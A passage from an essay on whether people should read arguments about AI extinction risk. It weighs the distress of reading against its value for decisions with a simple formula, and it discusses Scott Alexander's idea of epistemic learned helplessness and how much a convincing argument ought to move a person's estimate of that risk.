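The gardener could also put off the reading instead of doing it all tonight or never. If she is recovering from a bereavement, her distress might be 15 in six months' time instead of 30. Suppose the delay loses her 2 points because she makes one decision too early. The sum is then 0.4 × (8 + 5 − 15) + 3 − 2 = +0.2. That is barely better than never reading but much better than the −5 she would get by reading now. She should put a date in her calendar, since a delay without one can easily last for years. Waiting suits the engineer less well if his company plans to release a model next month.

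She could also read less, perhaps one essay by someone who thinks the danger is grave and one by someone who doesn't, and skip the comments. Or she could ask a narrower question. If only an estimate above two thirds would change her mind about having a child, she doesn't need to know whether the risk is 5% or 25%. With so little reading, she might happen on a weak argument for one side, so she should choose the essays on someone else's recommendation and not by which title looks less frightening.

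Or she could share the work. Reading with a friend might lower *D*, and the sum was already +3 when *D* was 10. A couple could agree that the calmer partner will do the reading and report only what affects a decision they have to make. She would then depend on his judgement, and he would take on some of the distress. This is fair only if he has agreed to it and also has someone to talk to.

Refusing to examine the arguments at all makes sense for the gardener only if none of these arrangements would do more good than harm. Even then, she can reconsider next year, when she may be less fragile or have more influence. An engineer or a legislator can use the same arrangements to make the duty to examine the arguments bearable, but not to avoid it.

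### Distrusting clever arguments

Some people avoid the arguments because they don't trust their ability to judge them, not because they expect distress. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the blogger Scott Alexander recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around catastrophes in the sky. Velikovsky seemed obviously right, then so did the rebuttals, and then so did the rebuttals to the rebuttals. Alexander stopped going back and forth after he read other cranks, whose theories were just as convincing but contradicted one another. He concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history and that he should believe the professors.

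If false arguments would convince someone with Alexander's problem as often as true ones, he learns nothing from finding an argument convincing. He should keep his old opinion after reading it, even if he is calm. Reading would give him no better choices, so *B* and *C* in the formula would be zero or worse even if *D* were zero. Distress could never justify keeping an old opinion in this way, because a frightened reader who has understood a good argument ought to change her estimate however much it hurts.

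Few people are completely unable to tell good arguments from bad ones. Suppose a woman puts the risk at 10%, and an argument for danger would convince her 60% of the time if the danger is real and 30% of the time if it isn't. If the argument convinces her, her estimate should rise to 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.27), or about 18%, which is a much smaller increase than her feeling of conviction suggests.

Alexander usually trusts his own reason, except with notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He is also glad that some people are less cautious, because only they can discover that something basic is wrong. His remedy of believing the professors works less well for AI than for Bronze Age history. Historians agree that Velikovsky was wrong, but AI experts disagree about the risk of extinction, so a person who defers to them has no good reason to put that risk at zero.

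Distrust of clever arguments can also be disguised fear. Someone who dismisses an essay predicting catastrophe because "you can prove anything with arguments", but then accepts an equally clever essay explaining why AI is harmless, is avoiding bad news.
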